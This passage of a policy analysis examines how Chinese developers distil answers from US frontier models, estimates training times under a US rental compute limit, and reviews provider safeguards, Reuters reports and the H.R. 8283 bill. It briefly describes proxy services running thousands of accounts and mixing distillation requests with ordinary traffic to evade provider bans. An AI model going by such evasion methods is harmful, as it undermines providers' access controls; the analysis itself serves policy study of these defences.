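A developer can also use distilled text in mid-training, which continues pretraining on selected text before fine-tuning. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Millidge writes that synthetic data from frontier models especially helps reasoning if the student is trained on it early, in mid-training or even during pretraining. Training on the 946 billion tokens that DeepSeek added for V3.2 would take about 13 days at the rental limit and over nine times as much compute as the worked example's fine-tuning. Distilled answers could make up part of such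 a mixture.

### What fits under the rental limit

The times for fine-tuning and pretraining follow from the limit's peak speed on 16-bit numbers and a utilisation of 25%:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s × 25% × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.62 × 10²² FLOP a day

Fine-tuning: 2.2 × 10²² ÷ 1.62 × 10²² ≈ 1.4 days

Pretraining: 3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.62 × 10²² ≈ 203 days

In a full year, the cluster would perform 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to pretrain a model like DeepSeek-V3 almost twice.

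By this arithmetic, a patient customer can train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 below the limit and then serve it to at least several hundred thousand users. That is hard to reconcile with the limit's stated purpose. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes the limit as preventing the use of chips at a level "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". SI stands for super intelligence, the term that a US executive order substitutes for AI.

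The description fits larger models better. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. The rented cluster would need eight months to train R1 and almost seven years to train o1. Both models are now old, and a model that took seven years to train would be obsolete long before it was finished.

Different assumptions change the time for pretraining but hardly affect the conclusion about fine-tuning. Pretraining takes between 145 and 338 days at utilisations of 15 to 35%, and 146 days at the pace DeepSeek recorded for V3, which benefited from 8-bit arithmetic. Even five fine-tuning passes at 15% utilisation would take only 11 days. The main exception is a developer that saves every step of its coding sessions as a separate example, which repeats so much text that training would take about a month.

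How officials apply the limit matters more. If it covers all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, ten companies with equal shares would each have the equivalent of 76 H100s. Fine-tuning would take each company two weeks, and pretraining more than five years. The chips in each share would also have too little on-board memory to hold the student's weights, gradients and running averages.

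### Larger students and domestic chips

A student with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as many operations per token. The next table compares the worked example's student with one that has 370 billion active parameters, both trained on the same number of tokens. It includes the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 and a cluster of 6,000 Huawei 910C chips. Huawei's researchers reported 30% utilisation on that number of Ascend chips. The 10% row uses an illustrative figure for a company with less experience of the hardware.

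| Cluster | Fine-tuning, 37 billion | Pretraining, 37 billion | Fine-tuning, 370 billion | Pretraining, 370 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 rented H100s at 25% | 33 hours | 203 days | 14 days | 5.6 years |
| 2,048 H800s at 25% | 12 hours | 75 days | 5 days | 2.1 years |
| 6,000 910Cs at 30% | 4 hours | 26 days | 43 hours | 9 months |
| 6,000 910Cs at 10% | 13 hours | 79 days | 5 days | 2.2 years |

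Even for fine-tuning, the larger student may not fit in the memory of the 760 H100s. If its total parameters also grow tenfold, to 6.7 trillion, the weights, gradients and running averages take up about 80,500 gigabytes, and the H100s hold 60,800. The same number of H200s would hold about 107,000 gigabytes, because each has 141. The H200 has the same TPP rating as the H100, so a customer near the rental limit can fine-tune a much larger student by choosing H200s. The customer could also move some of these values into ordinary server memory and accept slower training.

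If the compute for reinforcement learning also grew tenfold, that step would take about five months for the larger student at the rental limit. The pretraining times are optimistic, because a developer would probably want to train a larger model on more text. With ten times as much text, pretraining on the rented cluster would take more than 50 years.

No US rule caps the size of a cluster of Huawei chips in China. The 6,000 chips in the table total about 77 million TPP, which is more than six times the rental limit but only 6% of the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site as of August 2026. If a developer can run these chips as well as Huawei's own researchers do, the rental rule does little to prevent it from pretraining a model like DeepSeek-V3.

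It is much less certain that other companies can do that. According to Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Ascend chips significantly delayed V4.

Uren sees the delay as evidence that the controls are already hampering Chinese developers. He also cites a Chinese technology blogger who blames shortages of computing power and cash for V4 handling only text. The delay is the stronger evidence, because only one of the blogger's two shortages has to do with chips.

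Uren notes that most of Huawei's Ascend chips were historically made in Taiwan, in violation of sanctions, so controls on foundries can slow the growth of clusters like the one in the table.

Leaks also weaken the import limits. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would be over a million H100s, more than 500 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. This is at least as much computing power as the earlier combined total for smuggling, Huawei's production and legal sales.

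If the figure is right, the import limits can't keep a well-connected company from assembling a cluster of DeepSeek's size. They may still make it much harder to assemble one as large as the leading US developers have, because many companies share the smuggled chips and also need them for other work.

### Does distillation replace chips?

The main argument against relying on chip controls is that companies can buy answers from a rival's model instead of buying the chips they would need to generate similar ones. Lambert's view in Interconnects that APIs are a way to get more compute supports this argument, as does CNAS's point that using them spares domestic chips.

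Alibaba's campaign shows roughly how many chips this saves. If Alibaba had instead generated 1.5 trillion tokens with an open-weight model that has 37 billion active parameters, it would have needed 125,000 to 630,000 H800 GPU-hours, or about 60 to 280 chips running for three months. That is a small saving for one of China's largest technology companies.

The saving looks much larger if it includes the compute used to train the teacher. Without Claude's weights, Alibaba could produce answers of the same quality only by first building a model as good as Claude, with all the pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments this takes. An API customer avoids that work and pays a few cents for an answer. IAPS therefore concludes that API access alone is enough for distillation to partly circumvent the controls.

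Only part of that advantage carries over to the student, though. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving already includes the benefit of learning from a model someone else trained.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* presents distillation as the latest adaptation to chip controls, after stockpiling, smuggling and the use of foreign data centres. It distinguishes direct access to US computing power, through chips, from indirect access to US models' abilities, through their answers. Companies appear to want both. DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Blackwell chips, and IAPS thinks the model probably also relied on distillation. If both claims are true, access to a stronger model's answers didn't remove DeepSeek's need for advanced chips.

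Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly against treating chips as a permanent chokepoint. It says that developers can improve models through better algorithms, and that DeepSeek built a competitive model cheaply through better memory management and synthetic data. It also predicts that small, specialised models will become more valuable as more people use them. Small models do weaken the controls, since a few H800s can fine-tune a useful one in days or weeks.

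Better algorithms are a less convincing explanation of how Chinese companies could catch up. Like distillation, they don't narrow the gap if the leaders benefit just as much. Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute will find better algorithms faster, partly because testing them takes compute.

Lambert thinks restricting GPU sales would have a far greater effect than restricting distillation, and would be easier to enforce. He also doubts that distillation is crucial to how well Chinese companies train their models after pretraining. His position fits the step-by-step estimates. An API can replace the chips that would otherwise generate training examples, but those chips are a small part of what a developer needs.

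Lambert thinks a company that uses distillation can overtake its teacher. Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus model, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. A Chinese model trained by distillation could overtake a US model in the same way if the timing of releases favoured it. But Anthropic owned Opus and had its own chips for the rest of the training, so the example doesn't show that a company could do this with only the teacher's answers.

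### Size, renewal and users

Controls can still limit how large a student a company can build, how often it can replace the student, and how many people can use it.

The size of student models may become more of a problem as the leading US models grow. If students have to grow along with their teachers, every step a company performs on its own chips will take more compute. Epoch AI expects that US developers will soon have data centres with millions of GPUs each, while export controls and a lag in domestic chip production hold Chinese companies back. It thinks the gap in computing power is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years.

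How much chip controls slow a company's model updates depends on whether it needs a new base model. At the rental limit, one fine-tuning pass and a reinforcement learning stage like V3.2's would take about 16 days. Adding V3.2's mid-training would bring the total to about a month. A company could therefore update an existing model several times a year with answers from the newest closed model. If it also pretrained a new base model, the whole process would take over seven months, even if it needed no experiments.

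A developer can start collecting answers from a new teacher much faster than it can get a new base model. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day. If a developer has to wait months for a new base model, it can collect answers from several newer teachers in the meantime, but it has to use those answers to train an older student or store them for the next one.

Controls on serving become more important as a model gains users, because serving takes compute for as long as people use the model. Serving the worked example's student to ten million users, at ten requests each per day, would take between 1,900 and 9,400 H100s. The student with 370 billion active parameters would need ten times as many. Companies with customers in China can get around these controls by using Chinese chips, as DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips for V4 shows, but chips that are serving users aren't available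 for training.

Passing customers' requests to a closed model can't make up for much of the shortage. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days. If they were as long as the average request on OpenRouter, handling them with its own model would have taken Moonshot about three H100s for a model with 37 billion active parameters, or eight for one with 100 billion.

Serving capacity may also affect research. Epoch AI expects leading developers to gain an advantage from running more of the best AI systems to speed up their own work, although in April 2026 it considered the effect modest. A Chinese company with access to Claude can use the provider's chips to generate the code for an experiment, but the company still needs its own chips to run the experiment.

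## Restricting chips and restricting access together

Chip controls don't stop a developer from buying a closed model's answers, so US companies and officials are also trying to restrict access to the models. Both kinds of restriction tightened in late 2026. Anthropic added new protections against distillation in October, and the rule on rented computing power took effect in November. How much either restriction hurts a Chinese developer depends partly on the other.

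### How each restriction changes the other

A company can get training examples by buying a rival's answers or by generating text on its own chips. If the two are equally good, it should buy when:

price of the answers < GPU-hours to generate them × value of a GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is worth what a company could gain by using the chip for other work. If the company can't get more chips, that may be far more than the rental price.

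An open-weight model with 37 billion active parameters would need 8,300 to 42,000 GPU-hours to generate the worked example's 100 billion tokens. Buying those tokens from Claude Opus at the list price of $2.5 million would make sense only if a GPU-hour were worth at least $60 to $300 to the buyer. At the bulk-subscription price of about $180,000 estimated earlier, that threshold falls to between $4 and $22. Generating the text is therefore cheaper for a company that can rent as many H800s as it needs at $2 an hour, but a company short of chips might buy it. If Claude's answers are better than the open-weight model's, buying makes sense even when a GPU-hour is worth less than these thresholds.

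A company can get training examples from a rival model's answers or produce them with its own chips, so losing one source makes the other more valuable. But it also needs chips to train on the answers. Without any chips, it could do little more than resell the answers, as Moonshot did when it passed its customers' requests to Claude. Restricting chips therefore raises demand for a rival's answers but limits what a company can build with them.

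Blocking the answers pushes work back onto the company's own chips. How much depends on how often its own model succeeds. If a share p of its attempts are good enough to keep, it needs 1/p attempts on average for each example:

GPU-hours = GPU-hours to write one set of answers ÷ p

At a success rate of 10%, producing 100 billion usable tokens would take 83,000 to 420,000 GPU-hours. At 1%, it would take 830,000 to 4.2 million, and the upper figure is more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. If the model never succeeds, more chips won't help, and the company needs human experts or another teacher.

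### Four combinations

The table applies this to one update of an existing model, with a fine-tuning pass and a reinforcement learning stage like V3.2's. The smaller cluster is set at the rental limit. The larger one is an illustrative size for a company that can get the chips it wants.

| Cluster | Answers available | Answers blocked, 10% success | Answers blocked, 1% success |
|---|---|---|---|
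| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | 1.6–2.9 days | 5–19 days |
| 760 H100s | 16 days | 21–39 days | 2–8 months |

Without restrictions on chips or access, companies would still distil wherever a rival's answers were better or cheaper than their own. Money and research skill would limit them more than chips would.

If only chips are scarce, companies will probably query their rivals' models heavily, update existing base models often and rarely pretrain new ones. Collecting more answers would not shorten the 203 days the smaller cluster needs to pretrain a new base model.

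If access to a stronger model's answers is blocked but chips are not, companies would probably use more of their chips to generate and check text themselves. Each model update would take days or weeks longer, mostly because of fields where their own models rarely succeed.

Under both restrictions, companies have to use the same few chips for this extra work, experiments and pretraining. They will probably release models less often and look for other teacher models and other sources of computing power.

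The longest delays in the table are for a training set of 100 billion tokens. Generating a million examples of DeepSeek's average length at a 1% success rate would add only 2 to 12 days on the smaller cluster. Blocking access should therefore delay a company by months only if it needs a very large number of examples that its own model rarely produces correctly.

### What Reuters reported in November 2026

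Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It reported that Chinese groups are finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models on the output of US models, as China tries to offset tighter limits on its chip supply. The Deccan Chronicle carried the article on 17 November.

This is what we would expect when chips are scarce and models' answers are available. But a shortage of chips can't be the only motive for distillation, because Musk's xAI also distilled OpenAI's models, and US export controls don't limit its chip supply. The documents are also better evidence of how Chinese groups use US models than of how much less they would use them with more chips.

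A second Reuters article, published on 26 November, covers two companies affected by both restrictions. The table separates what had already happened from what the sources expected. It is based on the versions of the article in The Business Times and Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

| Claim | Source | Status on 26 November |
|---|---|---|
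| Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November | Two people familiar with the matter | Not yet released |
| Better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame | One of the two | Size of the effect not stated |
| The compute rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later | One person | Forecast |
| Safeguards slowed Moonshot, which began distilling Google and Meta models | One person familiar with Moonshot | Reported as under way |
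| Moonshot's six months between major releases could become twelve or more | People familiar with the matter | Forecast, if it loses all overseas computing power |

All the sources were anonymous. Z.ai and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) also stresses that the figures come from insiders. Several outlets repeated the figures without independently confirming them.

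The companies' reported responses match the predictions for both restrictions together. Besides turning to other teacher models, Moonshot is trying to rent more computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model.

#### Why the delays are hard to attribute

The compute rule can't have caused much of Z.ai's delay unless data centres had begun turning Chinese customers away in advance. Most of the delay came before the rule took effect. The rule was only a week old when Reuters published the article, and data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

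Other factors may have delayed Z.ai. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and larger training runs bring new engineering problems. The company has also partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips shows how much a change of hardware can delay training. Reuters' source said the safeguards were only part of the cause, and people close to a late project may prefer to blame outside events.

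Moonshot's figure can't be checked yet. Kimi K2.5 was in use by January 2026 and K3 came out in July, so K4 would come out in early 2027 if the interval is six months, or in the middle of that year if it is twelve.

The forecast also assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, while the rule still allows rentals below the limit. Those rentals make a big difference for small jobs but may not for pretraining. If K3 has 100 billion active parameters and Moonshot trained a similar model on as much text as DeepSeek-V3, pretraining would take about a year and a half on 760 H100s. KIberblick cites a report by The Information that overseas chips were crucial to developing K3.

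Rental prices give a little indirect evidence. The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell by 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index cited by The Business Times. The newspaper also reported that Asian data centres were approaching US clients to replace Chinese demand. Lost Chinese business may have contributed to the fall, but prices can move that much for many reasons.

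Nobody can yet say how many weeks of delay each restriction has caused, but comparing companies should provide better evidence. If developers with enough chips of their own also fall behind after losing access to US models, the safeguards are probably responsible. If delays increase mainly among companies that rent chips abroad, and mainly after the February deadline, the compute rule is the more likely cause.

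### How providers restrict access

Proxy services make Anthropic's ban on commercial access from China easy to evade. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that one service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary traffic. When Anthropic closed an account, the service opened another.

Wildeford and Bearman recommend checking the identity of customers, especially heavy users, and slowing or blocking accounts whose requests look like distillation. They also suggest suing the proxy services. Identity checks could work by making each account more expensive. If a usable false identity cost $100, identities for the 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba would have cost $2.5 million. The answers would have cost about $3.2 million at 11 cents each.

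Providers can also make their models' answers less useful for training. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes "preserved thinking", a feature Anthropic introduced in October that stops users from changing a conversation's history. This makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, which could reduce the value of a distillation campaign even if Anthropic never detects the accounts behind it.

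Restricting access to one model does little if a similar one stays available, as Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta shows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, since early April, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). This may help a provider recognise a company that another has just blocked.

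Even if providers can stop direct distillation campaigns, it is harder to keep companies from buying transcripts of other users' conversations from third parties. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, singles out these purchases as a continuing problem. SenseTime has already obtained Claude transcripts this way.

### Laws and orders against unauthorised distillation

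On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. It committed the administration to sharing information with companies, developing best practices and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. It also recognised that distillation has legitimate uses. IAPS called it a useful first step, but criticised it for leaving out specific penalties, rented computing power abroad, and the link between distillation and chips. The November rule has since addressed rented computing power, though it applies whether or not a customer distils anyone's model.

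The most developed proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Representative Huizenga of Michigan introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later. It is not law, and in mid-November Hansen was still urging the federal government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

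Under the bill, as IAPS describes it, the Commerce Department would identify foreign "entities of concern" that had extracted abilities from closed US models, along with providers of fraudulent accounts that help users get around regional bans. A committee of officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, Commerce's trade blacklist, and the president could block their property and transactions. The bill would also create a public list of offenders and a voluntary system for companies to share information with the department. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the spending needed at $35 million through 2031.

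FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, says the bill would close a loophole in the chip controls. IAPS supports the bill but wants it to include a review of whether antitrust and privacy laws keep companies from sharing information. It also wants the bill to treat extraction as trade-secret theft, which would make another set of sanctions available.

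#### The Entity List as a penalty

Sellers need a licence to supply a company on the Entity List with anything covered by the US export regulations, and officials usually start from a presumption of denial. The bill would therefore punish misuse of a model partly by restricting access to chips. The added penalty may be modest, because China's AI developers already need licences for the best US chips. Listing would have more effect on permitted hardware and on whether suppliers are willing to deal with the company. It wouldn't by itself stop false accounts from querying Claude.

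Z.ai is already on the list, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report also cites a US developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. Listing may have slowed Z.ai, but it did not stop the company from building a very capable model. The committees still recommend penalizing illicit extraction.

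The government has been cautious about listing others. According to Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found no listings over distillation as of October.

In November, the Commerce Department added the data-centre company Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia to the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department didn't say in the rule that any diversion had occurred. One of the seven, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times. The listings could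 therefore affect Alibaba, which has been accused of distillation, although the department's stated reason was the risk of chip diversion.

*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a narrower approach, an October proposal to have NIST, the US standards agency, help companies counter foreign distillation campaigns. Such guidance would help providers protect their models without requiring the government to punish anyone.

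### Objections and replies

#### Enforcement

Nathan Lambert argued that GPU sales are easier to restrict than distillation. A large cluster needs a building, power and a supplier, while someone whose account is closed can quickly regain access through a proxy service. Violations are also often hard to prove afterwards, because examining a student model reveals little about where its training text came from.

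Wildeford and Bearman accept that no company can solve the problem alone, and want penalties for both the distillers and the proxy services. The reported delays suggest that safeguards can slow a company even if they don't stop every request. Some chips also get past export controls, as the estimates of smuggling show. But 10,000 chips are much harder to hide than the text of 10,000 conversations, which favours Lambert's view.

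#### Harm to open research

Many researchers train models on text from stronger ones. Fudan University cites Lambert's view that "synthetic data" is a better name for most of what people now call distillation. It gives Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna as examples of US academic models built with GPT output. A broad law against the practice could discourage such work.

*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports similar concerns about H.R. 8283. Critics say the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at any time. They want the law to apply only to cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to exempt open-source and safety research. They also ask for a public summary of the evidence against each company, because the government might otherwise rely on accusations by AI developers.

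The bill targets foreign entities of concern, so its penalties should not reach most American academics. Providers' own safeguards are more likely to affect researchers, since they apply to every customer. Open-weight teachers such as R1 would remain available, and Guha and colleagues built OpenThoughts3 without a closed US model to write the answers.

#### A temporary setback for some companies

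Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected (unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects), argues that Chinese companies distil closed models mainly because they lack good training data. US developers can buy examples from firms that pay software engineers and consultants to produce them. Xu found no comparable industry in China. One team told his group that it had tried Chinese vendors and found the quality poor.

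By this account, a cut-off would mostly hurt independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses. Xu expects the setback to be temporary because producing data, unlike making advanced chipmaking machines, is a low-margin business that is easy to enter. He thinks Chinese vendors will appear if there is demand. Human-written examples would also replace the missing answers without using many chips.

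Xu wrote this before Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba became public, when all the accused companies were independent. Alibaba has since been accused of the largest reported campaign, which weakens his division between the two groups. But a large company may send many requests because it can afford them, and still manage well without the answers. Both companies in Reuters' article on delays are independent, as Xu would predict, but Reuters gave no comparable information about Alibaba or ByteDance.

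Wildeford and Bearman argue that even a temporary setback could matter because developers increasingly use AI to speed up AI research, so a company that falls behind may also improve more slowly. They concede that people dispute how much ability distillation transfers, so the value of any delay is uncertain. A data industry would also take time to build, and meanwhile the chip limits would make it harder for companies to generate their own examples.

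#### Self-reliance and retaliation

Fudan University accuses the US of a double standard, since American companies also train on other models' outputs and build on Chinese ones. It expects restrictions on distillation to raise costs late in training and cause a shortage of good synthetic data in the short term, but to speed up independent innovation later. Z.ai's new data centre and Moonshot's plan to approach Chinese chipmakers fit that prediction, but the chip controls alone already gave both companies a reason to seek domestic hardware, and a replacement may not be as good as what they lost.

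China's government has also threatened "countermeasures" if the US tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman told the US in June to stop politicising trade and technology. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. This would affect American companies such as Anysphere, which built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but would lose access to later versions.
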